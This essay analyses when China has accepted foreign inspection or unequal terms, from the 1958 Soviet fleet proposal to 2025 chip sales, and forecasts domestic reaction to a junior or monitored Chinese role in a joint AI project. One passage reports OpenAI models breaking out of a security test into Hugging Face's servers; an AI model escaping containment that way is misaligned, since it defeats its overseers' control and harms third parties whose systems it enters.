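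Many Chinese internet users enjoyed Trump's visit to Beijing. The Straits Times' *Chinese public greets Trump in Beijing with AI memes, confidence* describes jokes, excitement and pride at seeing China treated as an equal. One Weibo user with more than six million followers wrote that the two countries were talking as equal powers for the first time in about 130 years. HotNews.ro's *Chinezii l-au urmărit cu atenție pe Trump la Beijing și au observat*, a Romanian summary of *South China Morning Post* reporting, describes users who admired Trump for returning the Chinese defence minister's salute, and one who suggested that Trump had not thought Britain or Japan worth such courtesy. Journalists picked these comments from those that censors had left online, so the comments are a poor guide to what most people thought.

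A year after the Busan photographs, Chinese officials were apparently happy for the public to see Xi being friendly to the American president. In September Trump had waited on the tarmac near Washington to greet Xi. Xi did the same for him in Shenzhen on 18 November and hugged him briefly, but left a lower-ranking official to meet Vladimir Putin (The Daily Beast's *Trump ‘Bro Hugs’ Dictator After Carefully Edging Down AF1 Stairs* describes both greetings). Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by going to the airport, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's main evening news showed the greeting, and Xinhua reported that Trump had thanked Xi for coming, according to *From Protocol to Propaganda* (2026), an article on the partisan American site PJ Media.

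None of these reports describes Chinese criticism of the hug, or censors deleting any. The complaints recorded in May were mild. Some Beijing residents grumbled about the traffic, and one Weibo user warned that Trump was fickle and that China should keep other options open in case he tore up an agreement. People may have liked the hug, disliked it quietly, or written angry posts that censors removed before any journalist saw them. The decision to broadcast the hug is better evidence than the lack of complaints, because it suggests that the leadership did not expect much harm.

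This is more impressive because Washington had tightened its chip controls two days earlier, and a nationalist could easily have asked why Xi was embracing the man responsible. Xi seems to have judged that he could risk the gesture. He also had a practical reason for it, since Beijing wanted Trump to restrain the officials pushing for more controls.

But China gave up nothing of substance with the hug. Trump had greeted Xi at an airport first, so Xi was returning a courtesy, and Chinese media could present the exchange as respect between equals. The Weibo user who celebrated talks between equal powers in May would find it much harder to celebrate an agreement that gave China the smaller vote.

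## What happened when China was asked to accept inspection or unequal terms before?

No one has yet offered China a smaller vote in an AI project, but foreign governments have often made comparable requests. They have asked it to share ownership of its defences, let experts onto its ships and into its laboratories, or accept stricter trade rules than other countries, and it has sometimes agreed.

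Chinese leaders might refuse inspection or unequal terms because they fear the public, because they fear rivals in the elite, or because the terms are bad for China. If the public is the main obstacle, leaders should be more willing to accept terms they can keep secret. Secrecy should matter much less if the main obstacle is the terms themselves or elite rivals, who usually know the terms anyway.

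### A fleet half owned by Moscow

In April 1958 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed that the Soviet Union and China build a long-wave radio station in China to communicate with submarines in the Pacific. Moscow would pay about 70 percent of the cost. In July the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, responded to a Chinese request for help in building a navy, including nuclear-powered submarines, by proposing a joint fleet, half Soviet and half Chinese, with bases along the Chinese coast. He couldn't say who would command it. Khrushchev later claimed that Yudin had garbled the message. *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov 2024) leaves open whether he had.

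The Chinese public knew nothing about either request. Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July to repair the damage, and the Chinese asked to keep his visit secret until he had left. The communiqué announced complete unity of views.

Mao himself was the main objector. On 22 July 1958 he lectured Yudin, the Soviet ambassador, for five hours. He said that the Russians regarded the Chinese as inferior, and he sarcastically offered them China's army, industry and entire coastline, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958). Mao said he was the only Chinese leader in the room who was angry, but Zhou Enlai, the premier, added that the Politburo unanimously agreed with Mao's points.

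Mao also asked how Moscow would explain a joint fleet to the Chinese people, and said the radio station was another thing the leadership "cannot explain to the people". Records of Chinese leaders citing public opinion in private are rare. But Mao was making the argument to a foreign ambassador, as Deng did to Japanese visitors in 1987, and he had little reason to fear the public. He had just overcome his colleagues' resistance to the Great Leap Forward, his campaign for very rapid industrial growth, and he could keep the Soviet requests out of the newspapers. He gave his doctor a simpler reason, that the Russians wanted to control China. Khrushchev eventually decided that he had underestimated the Chinese leadership's nationalist feelings, and he didn't mention the public.

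The fleet proposal ended when Khrushchev disowned it, but the two countries agreed to build the radio station on different terms. China insisted on owning the station and, as Mao said in *Remarks, Mao Zedong, Concerning the Soviet Request on Establishing a Special Long-wave* (1958), on covering its cost. It would accept only a loan and technical help, and both countries would use the station. Their defence ministers signed an agreement on Chinese terms on 3 August, less than two weeks after Mao's outburst. Mao could therefore accept a station on Chinese soil that served the Soviet navy, so long as the Soviet Union did not own any of it.

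Mao refused the fleet proposal even though it would have given China a half share. He thought the stronger partner would run the fleet anyway. But he cared about equal rights. He told Yudin that in wartime Soviet forces could use Chinese ports if the agreement also let Chinese forces operate on Soviet territory. He wanted that clause even if China never used it.

Refusing was risky because China depended heavily on Soviet aid. Moscow later declined to help with nuclear submarines, and in June 1959 it cancelled its promise of nuclear weapons technology, though by then the two parties were quarrelling about many other things. Mao's own nationalism and fear of Soviet control explain the refusal better than pressure from the public or his colleagues does.

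### American equipment in Xinjiang

Twenty years later China let another superpower, the United States, install military equipment on its territory. Washington wanted to monitor Soviet missile tests, but the Iranian revolution had closed two of its listening stations in early 1979. The mountains of Xinjiang, in China's far west, were close to a Soviet test site. The proposed stations would monitor the Soviet Union, so China was not being asked to accept inspection of its own conduct.

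According to what the online forum post *Sino-American SIGINT posts in China during the Cold War* presents as a 1981 New York Times report, China was reluctant at first, apparently because it worried about cooperating too closely with the United States. There is no sign of wider objection, since almost nobody knew about the plan. NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022), based on reporting by the journalist Jane Perlez, describes Deng visiting the headquarters of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) late at night, after the staff had gone home, and agreeing to the plan with its director. China had refused to commit until Washington established diplomatic relations, which happened that January.

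The terms suited Beijing. American C-141 aircraft delivered the equipment, and about two dozen American technicians trained the Chinese technicians who then ran the stations. Both countries shared the data. Americans visited only occasionally, according to Time magazine.

American news media exposed the arrangement in June 1981. U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, with China's Help* (1981) said that American officials feared exposure would embarrass Chinese leaders and endanger further cooperation. The intelligence partnership still lasted about a decade, so publicity alone did not make Beijing abandon terms it had accepted in secret. But state media could keep the story from most Chinese people in 1981, so the leadership never had to defend the stations to an informed public.

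Self-interest explains this case well. Both governments saw the Soviet Union as their main enemy, and Deng wanted Western technology. *Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter* (Peng 2020), a history thesis based on American, Chinese and Russian sources, argues that technology was Deng's main reason for starting anti-Soviet cooperation with the United States.

### The search of the *Yinhe*

In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The United States demanded an inspection and sent ships and aircraft to follow the vessel. Ports in the Gulf would not let the ship dock, and it drifted for about three weeks in August.

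The Chinese public knew about the dispute because Beijing publicised it, denying the charge and accusing Washington of bullying. Chinese newspapers also objected loudly, and many Chinese people still remember the episode as a humiliation.

China nevertheless agreed to a search, which began in late August at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials conducted it, and American experts attended as advisers to the Saudis. The inspectors checked more than 600 containers and found none of the chemicals. On 4 September, the Chinese foreign ministry demanded an apology and compensation. Washington refused to apologise and said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

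Chinese leaders had a practical reason to agree, since the ship could not deliver its cargo until someone cleared it. They were probably also confident that it carried nothing incriminating, so a search would embarrass the Americans. The International Olympic Committee was about to vote on Beijing's bid for the 2000 Games, and a long dispute over poison gas would not have helped. Public anger may have influenced the form of the search, because Saudi inspectors on a foreign dock were easier to accept than American sailors boarding at sea. But that anger did not stop China from accepting a one-sided inspection that its own public knew about.

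China had opened every container and proved its point but received no apology, which gave Chinese nationalists a grievance they could use against later inspections.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

In the same year, China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to declared military sites and a selection of civilian chemical plants. China deposited its ratification on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States, and has since received hundreds of inspections.

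The inspections have caused no visible backlash, even though the treaty and China's membership are public and foreigners with legal immunity enter Chinese factories. The government boasts of its record. Most objections came from officials during the negotiations. They worried especially about challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another of cheating and inspectors arrive at short notice. When China joined, it warned other members against abusing the right to request them.

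The Convention has several features that make it easier to defend:

- Its rules bind the United States as well as China, even though American law leaves the president a way to refuse an inspection.
- China sits on the OPCW's Executive Council and helps to oversee the inspectorate.
- A government can reject individual inspectors in advance, so China need not admit a particular American.
- Japan has to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

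The last of these is unusual because the treaty requires a former invader to destroy the chemical weapons it left in China. A Chinese official can use the national humiliation narrative to defend the treaty. Membership also helped China's chemical industry, since the Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

National interest and concern for China's reputation probably explain most of this decision. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston argued that China accepted some arms control agreements in the 1990s partly because it wanted to be seen as responsible and to avoid isolation. This kind of opinion can push leaders towards accepting inspection, but it was the opinion of other governments.

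### Laboratories in Wuhan

China also belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO), but the WHO's second request to investigate the origins of COVID-19 failed. In early 2021 an international team spent four weeks in China, two of them in quarantine, and worked with Chinese scientists on a joint report that called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the question needed more investigation, and on 16 July he proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories and research institutions in Wuhan.

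The government denounced the proposal on television, so everyone in China could learn of it. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of health, told reporters on 22 July that China could not accept the plan, which he called arrogant and disrespectful of common sense. State media demanded an investigation of Fort Detrick, a US Army laboratory in Maryland. The *Global Times* started an online petition calling for the investigation and claimed 25 million signatures within weeks.

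Public opinion was hostile, but the government had done much to make it so. Chinese officials had been suggesting since March 2020 that the virus might have come from America, and they had restricted access to data on early cases before the second phase was proposed. China most likely refused because an audit offered it almost no benefit. Evidence of an accident would do China enormous damage, and if the auditors found nothing, critics could still say that Beijing had hidden the evidence. In May 2021, President Biden had ordered his intelligence agencies to look into a possible laboratory leak, which made it easy for Beijing to describe the WHO's request as part of an American campaign.

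A week of searching could settle whether containers on the *Yinhe* held a chemical. Proving that no accident ever happened in a laboratory is much harder, so China could not expect an audit to clear its name.

The anger Beijing encouraged might have made it hard to reverse course later, but there is little sign that Beijing wanted to, so nobody can tell. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China still had not supplied much of the information the group had asked for.

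### American accountants in Hong Kong

Since 2002 American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. For more than a decade China kept the PCAOB from inspecting firms on the mainland and in Hong Kong. Chinese officials cited sovereignty and the protection of state secrets, since audit papers can contain sensitive information about a company's customers and the government. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. The ban threatened around 200 Chinese companies, including the online retailer Alibaba.

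China and the United States signed the agreement on audit papers on 26 August 2022 and announced it the same day. Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan just over three weeks earlier, and Chinese nationalists were still angry. If public hostility to America were enough to prevent a concession, it would probably have done so then. The agreement caused no noticeable backlash, since few people have strong feelings about audit papers and many investors were relieved.

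Chinese officials had been the main objectors, and they dealt with their objections before the agreement. In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that required Chinese officials to lead any on-site inspection. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which took some of the most sensitive companies out of the arrangement.

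The two governments then described the agreement differently. The PCAOB stressed that it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and that it could see complete documents and take testimony. The Chinese regulator stressed that the agreement was reciprocal, since each side could inspect firms in the other's jurisdiction, and said that Chinese officials would take part in interviews and help provide the documents. In practice, the Americans wanted to inspect Chinese auditors far more than the Chinese wanted to inspect American ones. More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, and in December the board declared that it had gained complete access for the first time.

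Beijing was giving in to an American threat. Respondents in Quek and Johnston's experiment disliked giving in when the threat was military. Beijing agreed because of the economic stakes, having rejected similar requests for years until Congress made refusal expensive. Reciprocity and the choice of Hong Kong probably made the agreement easier to accept.

### Zhu Rongji and the World Trade Organization

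China's entry to the WTO is the most important case of unequal terms, and the one in which a Chinese leader suffered most visibly for offering concessions. The United States wanted China to cut tariffs, open industries such as banking and telecommunications, and accept special rules after it joined.

In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji took a generous offer to Washington. President Clinton turned it down, fearing that Congress would reject it, and American officials published a list of Zhu's concessions without Chinese consent. Zhu had no agreement, and Chinese officials, executives and students could now read what he had been willing to give up.

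Ministries and state companies that faced foreign competition attacked Zhu, as did nationalist critics, some of whom compared the list to the Twenty-One Demands, Japan's 1915 ultimatum that would have given it extensive control over China. Joseph Fewsmith described these attacks in *China and the WTO* (1999). The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May made matters worse, since Zhu now seemed to have courted a country that killed Chinese journalists. There were rumours that he had offered to resign.

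Beijing suspended the negotiations after the bombing. But President Jiang Zemin still supported membership, and in November Zhu stepped in personally to conclude a deal. China won a few improvements, including a lower limit on foreign ownership in telecommunications, but the terms were broadly similar to those Zhu had offered in April. He remained premier until his term ended in 2003.

China joined the WTO in December 2001 on unequal terms. Other members could use a special safeguard against surging Chinese imports for twelve years. They could also use, for fifteen years, a method of calculating dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) that tended to produce higher duties on Chinese goods. WTO committees would review China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review by the tenth. No other new member had faced a review of this kind. In *Integrating China into the Global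 Economy* (2002), the economist Nicholas Lardy considered the terms much more demanding than those other members had accepted.

China had publicly agreed to be monitored, but it then gave the monitors as little help as it could and often refused to give written answers to their questions. The reviews were tedious meetings in Geneva that few Chinese people paid attention to.

Elite politics best explains the delay in 1999, because officials whose ministries stood to lose from the deal used nationalist anger against Zhu. They could point to the concessions in his published offer, and the bombing made more people willing to listen. China's eventual acceptance is easier to explain, because Jiang and Zhu wanted export markets, foreign investment and outside pressure to reform state companies, and thought these were worth the discriminatory terms. The case shows that publicizing a concession can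 hurt the leader who made it without changing his country's final decision.

### A trade deal rejected and then signed

Twenty years later, during Trump's first trade war, the United States again tried to write detailed obligations for China. By April 2019 negotiators had a draft of about 150 pages. Washington wanted China to commit to changing its laws on issues such as trade secrets and forced technology transfer, and it wanted to be able to impose tariffs if China broke its promises.

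The public had not seen the draft. Reuters reported that Beijing sent it back in early May with many of the legal commitments deleted. Trump responded by raising tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Xi had ordered the changes after consulting other Party leaders, and that some of them had thought the draft would look like a surrender of sovereignty. Vice-Premier Liu He, who led the Chinese negotiators, said the text had to be balanced because every country has its dignity. In a June white paper, the Chinese government accused Washington of insisting on requirements that interfered with China's sovereign affairs.

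Most of the nationalist media campaign came after the breakdown. A newsreader on state television said that China would fight to the end if it had to, and the state film channel replaced its evening schedule with old films about the Korean War. Xi visited the starting point of the Long March, the Communists' retreat of 1934 and 1935, and spoke of a new Long March.

Weiss and Wallace argued in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (2021) that this campaign, by presenting the trade war as part of a national struggle, like the Opium War and the Korean War, persuaded people to bear its costs and showed Washington that the government meant to stand firm. They argued that it also made concessions politically harder at home. If they are right, the government had partly created the constraint it faced later that year.

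That constraint cannot explain why Beijing rejected the draft in May, when the campaign had barely begun. It also did not stop Liu from signing the "Phase One" agreement in Washington on 15 January 2020. China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods and services over two years and accepted a long list of obligations on intellectual property, while the United States kept most of its tariffs.

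The drafters tried to make these terms look mutual. After many of China's intellectual property obligations, they added that existing American measures already provide equivalent treatment, so the United States did not have to change anything. Each country set up an office to handle complaints. If talks failed, either could impose penalties, and the other could not retaliate against penalties imposed in good faith, although it could leave the agreement. China could in principle use this procedure too, but only the United States had a long list of promises to enforce.

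Both governments published the agreement when they signed it. Some Chinese internet users complained that China had given too much, but no serious backlash followed. This may be because the authorities locked down Wuhan eight days later and people had more urgent things to discuss. China also never had to fulfil the whole agreement. According to the economist Chad Bown, it bought only 58 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy, and so none of the additional $200 billion.

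The leadership's own view of sovereignty, perhaps reinforced by elite criticism, best explains the refusal in May. Economic interest mattered more in the January acceptance, since the economy was slowing and the deal cancelled some planned tariffs and halved others. Beijing had also removed some of the terms it most disliked, including the explicit demands for new legislation. Public opinion may have influenced the wording, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

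### "Not our best stuff"

In July 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip that it had made weaker to comply with export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that America would not sell China its best chips, or even its second or third best. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

Lutnick's remarks quickly reached Chinese readers, many of whom were scornful. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20. Its notice mentioned that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. In August the Financial Times reported that officials had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, partly because some senior leaders found the remarks insulting.

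This is the weakest case in the set. The regulator's notice and Lutnick's interview are on record, but the claim that he insulted Chinese leaders comes from unnamed sources. Beijing already had good reasons to discourage purchases, since it wanted customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers and feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. If the report is accurate, Lutnick may have made an unattractive offer harder to accept by saying openly that it was meant to keep China behind. Nothing suggests that the leaders he offended acted because they feared the public.

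### Does any feature go with acceptance?

The table lists the terms as foreigners first proposed them to Beijing, so the radio station proposal counts as a refusal even though China later accepted a station under Chinese ownership. The trade war appears twice because Beijing rejected one text and signed another.

| | Secret at the time? | Mutual terms? | Multilateral? | Large gain for China? | Result |
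|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint fleet, 1958** | Yes | On paper | No | Yes | Refused |
| **Jointly owned radio station, 1958** | Yes | Shared use | No | Moderate | Refused |
| **Listening posts, 1979** | Yes | Shared data | No | Yes | Accepted |
| ***Yinhe*, 1993** | No | No | No | Moderate | Accepted |
| **Chemical weapons inspections, from 1997** | No | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Accepted |
| **WTO entry, 1999–2001** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
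| **Draft trade deal, May 2019** | Mostly | No | No | Moderate | Refused |
| **Trade deal, January 2020** | No | On paper | No | Moderate | Accepted |
| **WHO laboratory audits, 2021** | No | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| **Audit inspections, 2022** | No | On paper | No | Yes | Accepted |
| **H20 chips, 2025** | No | No | No | Moderate | Discouraged |

China accepted six of the eleven proposals: five of the seven that were public, and one of the four that its public knew little about. If fear of the public were the main reason for refusing, one would expect China to have accepted the little-known proposals more often. These counts don't show that secrecy makes acceptance less likely, because governments publicize the agreements they are proud of, and historians know about the secret refusals of 1958 only because archives later opened.

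China accepted proposals slightly more often when they included some element of reciprocity, agreeing to four of those six and two of the five without any. The reciprocity was often limited, as in 2020 and 2022, but Chinese officials still made an effort to obtain or publicize it. Mao similarly asked for the right to use Soviet ports, even though China might never use them.

Presenting a proposal as multilateral made little difference. China accepted two of the three multilateral proposals and four of the other eight. The WHO case shows why a multilateral label may not be enough. Beijing saw the request as American pressure through an international body, and the WHO was asking to investigate China in particular.

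The size of the gain looks like a more promising explanation, because China accepted three of the four proposals that offered a large gain and three of the other seven. But with so few cases, this could easily be chance. If the six acceptances were spread at random across the eleven cases, at least three would fall among the four large-gain cases about 35 percent of the time. Whoever codes the size of the gain also knows how each case ended, and may judge the gain to be larger where China accepted. The joint fleet is coded as a large gain because it might have brought China advanced submarines, but Mao plainly did not see it as one.

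Control over the foreigners may matter more than any of these features. Chinese technicians ran the listening posts, Saudi officials led the search of the *Yinhe*, and Chinese officials took part in the audit interviews. The radio station became acceptable once China owned it. In each case a Chinese spokesman could deny that an outside power was in charge. But this pattern comes from these same cases, so they can't be used to test it, and WTO entry does not fit it well.

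### The cases that are missing

Most of these cases are well known because something dramatic happened, and quiet acceptances are easier to overlook. China has let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civil nuclear sites since 1989, but few people outside the field know about it. A fuller list would probably include many more routine agreements, and China's rate of acceptance might be higher.

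The cases also aren't independent. The officials who negotiated in January 2020 had learned from the failure in May 2019, and those who rejected the WHO's audits could remember the *Yinhe*. China in 1958 was poor and dependent on Soviet help, while by 2021 it had the world's second-largest economy, so the same terms might have led to very different results.

The evidence is also uneven across the cases. There are detailed records of what Mao said in private in 1958, but for the decisions of 2019 to 2025 there are mainly public statements and anonymous reports. Public opinion may therefore have influenced the recent decisions more than the available evidence shows.

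Finally, foreign governments don't make every demand they would like to. They may ask only when they think Beijing might agree, which would raise the acceptance rate and leave the terms that Chinese leaders would find hardest to defend out of the record. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection in another member country, including China. No member requested one anywhere in the convention's first quarter-century, so it is unknown whether Beijing would let the inspectors in.

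## Would a junior, monitored or inspected role in an AI project bring a backlash?

No Chinese leader has had to defend a smaller vote or foreign inspectors in an AI project. But Chinese officials, scholars and newspapers argued about AI and the United States throughout 2026, and both critics and defenders of such a project would probably reuse those arguments.

### The official line

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable AI, to allow time to manage its risks. He also urged Washington to tighten its chip controls on China. The *Global Times* responded with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026). The editorial accused Amodei of trying to hold back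 Chinese AI and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry said Amodei's essay showed that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. On 14 September, Trump himself dismissed calls to slow down.

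These replies are weak evidence that Beijing opposes cooperation on AI safety. Amodei had openly asked Washington to keep chips from China, so a Chinese official could object to his essay and still want to work with Americans on safety. People who complain that foreigners are shutting China out of AI governance presumably want China to take part.

For two years, Chinese regulators had also been writing about the danger Amodei described. NDTV's *Explained*, a Reuters report, traces the warnings through the AI safety frameworks issued under China's internet regulator. The first, in September 2024, did not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence. The third, in September 2026, warned of a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when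 Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should always remain under human control, and he said the same to Trump four months later. He also told the conference that AI is like a fine horse that must run steadily as well as fast. *Make the Fine Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, said that running fast depends on independent innovation and that foreign technology barriers only increase the risks.

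That same week, the American company OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zhong (2026) wrote in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, published on the *Qiushi* website, that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. Zhong blamed the accident on America's market-led approach and ended by opposing any country that puts its own security above that of others.

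The official line supports cooperation on safety but attaches conditions. In *Speed Up Building a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*, a *People's Daily* article of 1 December, Zhang (2026) calls for countries to work together on risk assessment, safety testing and emergency response, provided that China protects its national security and development interests. A defender and a critic of a joint project could each quote part of that sentence to support their position.

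The commentary most relevant to inspection is Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, which followed a suggestion by Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, that the two countries learn from Cold War arms control. It accepts the principle of "reciprocal constraints", but warns that Washington could present unilateral constraints as arms control. It also insists that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technologies. As a first step, it proposes arrangements for both countries on reporting incidents and on testing AI agents that exceed their permissions.

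*Global Times* commentators don't make policy, and their editors could change the paper's line overnight. But the paper had not softened it by late November, days after Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. Its article *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* mocked an American prediction that China would eventually become afraid of AI and rein in its own companies.

### What the experts think

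Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than officials. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the *People's Daily* that making superintelligence safe would require global cooperation and an international body with the power to act (People's Daily, 2026, in Chinese). He thought it better to slow down a little than to rush into disaster. China Daily published the English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), in February with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Seven months later, the *Global Times* attacked an American for proposing to slow down. The main difference was that the American had also called for cutting off China's supply of chips.

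Chinese experts can also support cooperation while rejecting a particular American proposal. In June, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that the two countries should not neglect safety, in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States*. In September, the *Global Times* quoted Xiao and two other researchers against Amodei, and Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In April, two prominent Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, met Western colleagues in London. The participants signed a statement asking governments to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026).

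Other experts doubt that nuclear-style inspection suits AI. Su and Jia (2025), in *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, argue that the nuclear analogy overlooks how differently the two technologies work, and that a Cold War frame ignores every country except China and the United States. Such scholars might oppose an inspection regime without feeling humiliated by it.

Chinese companies also see less urgency. The Korea Times reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried Americans, and said developers might need to speed up before they could feel those risks. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be to shut it down, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. Officials who are confident they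 could do this have less reason to accept foreign help.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks that Beijing will act on large-scale AI risks only once it sees them as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. In *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026), he compares AI with climate change. China resisted binding limits on emissions for years, and some Chinese commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" to stop the country from developing. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and their 2006 report found that it already threatened the country's food supply. In 2011 Beijing made clean technology central to its five-year plan, and the conspiracy talk stopped. Chan says it is unclear whether censors contributed to this.

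If Chan is right, the hostile commentary followed the policy and did not stop it from changing. But climate policy is a poor guide to inspection, because China never agreed to let foreigners into its power stations to check its emissions, even after it became convinced that the danger was real. At the Copenhagen talks in 2009, three years after the report, Chinese negotiators resisted international verification of China's emissions cuts. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, reviews of each country's progress must be non-intrusive and respect national sovereignty.

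### What the public thinks

Much less is known about ordinary people's views, though they have had a chance to hear the American warnings. In September, the *Global Times* reported three Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity before the end of this decade (translated by Cowhig in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The same day Guancha, the private site that publishes so much hostile news about Western democracies, ran a long and alarmed account of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm*, 2026). Guancha's readers could have concluded that AI is dangerous, that American companies are reckless, or both.

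News coverage doesn't show what those readers thought, because the published reports on Amodei's essay quote officials, editors and researchers rather than Chinese internet users. The clearest recent case of public anger about AI concerned jobs. In November 2026, social media users threatened to boycott Lao Gan Ma, a popular brand of chilli sauce, over claims that an AI inspection system had cut its quality-control staff from 600 to 48. The company denied the claims, according to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

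Critics would find a joint project with the United States easier to attack than a chilli sauce factory, but they would first have to interest people in voting shares and computing meters. Many people might care more about whether they would lose their jobs because of the project.

### Manus and NeurIPS

A dispute in 2026 came closer to the subject of a joint AI project. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents founded by Chinese engineers who later moved it to Singapore. China's commerce ministry announced a review in January, and in April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. Officials acted because they did not want an American company to take over technology developed in China. There were no protests, and officials didn't need public pressure to act.

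The second dispute was about exclusion. In March, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, published rules that barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions, and linked to a list broad enough to include major Chinese technology companies. The China Computer Federation, a professional body, urged researchers to boycott the conference. The China Association for Science and Technology, which answers to the Party, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend. The organisers apologised within days, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and narrowed the rule.

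The angry scientists had expertise and good connections, and their protest worked. But they were angry with foreigners rather than with the Chinese government, so this was not the kind of backlash that matters here. They were also demanding equal entry to an international institution, which a supporter of a joint AI project could use to their advantage.

### Five sets of terms

The forecasts for each role assume that Xi has signed the agreement, that its main terms are public, and that the United States is the leading partner. They cover the first two years.

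A minority vote would be the easiest term for the public to understand, because anyone can see that 20 percent is less than 55. American politicians would probably repeat the figures. A minority vote would contradict Wang Yi's statement that neither country stands above the other. It would also contradict the principle, stated in Meng's *People's Daily* article *Mastering the Fine Horse of AI* (2026), that all countries, strong or weak, have an equal right to develop and use AI. The strongest objections would come from online nationalists and from diplomats who have spent years demanding equality.

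Giving China a minority vote in an AI project would most likely bring a burst of online criticism. China has had a smaller share of the votes than the United States at the International Monetary Fund for decades. It holds about 6 percent, while the United States holds about 16.5 percent and can veto major decisions. Chinese officials complain about this, and Beijing founded a development bank in which it holds a veto, but no Chinese leader has visibly suffered for staying in the Fund. The comparison is imperfect because the Fund has around 190 members and its votes roughly follow economic weight, so China's share does not appear to single it out.

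Delayed access would be less conspicuous at first, but it would recur with every new model. The main objectors would be developers, who would know what American agencies had been using for six months, and their employers. Delay would also contradict the promise of equal rights to use AI and remind people of Howard Lutnick's remark that America would not sell China its best chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China at all, so a six-month delay would be an improvement for Chinese users. Chinese companies also have models nearly as powerful as the American ones, according to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026). The most likely result is again online criticism, probably milder than a minority vote would draw.

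Few people would see the meters used for continuous monitoring, and fewer would understand what they measured, but engineers, cloud companies and security officials would know exactly. If only China had to install meters, this would contradict the official demand that AI be "secure and controllable", which in China usually means free of foreign control. In *What Do We Need More of as AI Grows Stronger?*, published in a Party journal, Yang (2026) admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips and calls control of core technology a bottom line. China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in its chips, so it would find it awkward to approve similar functions for monitoring.

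The most likely level of backlash is therefore criticism from elites, most of it private. Foreigners would have trouble detecting it, which is the main reason confidence in this forecast is low. The public would become involved if someone leaked a story about Chinese data flowing to Washington.

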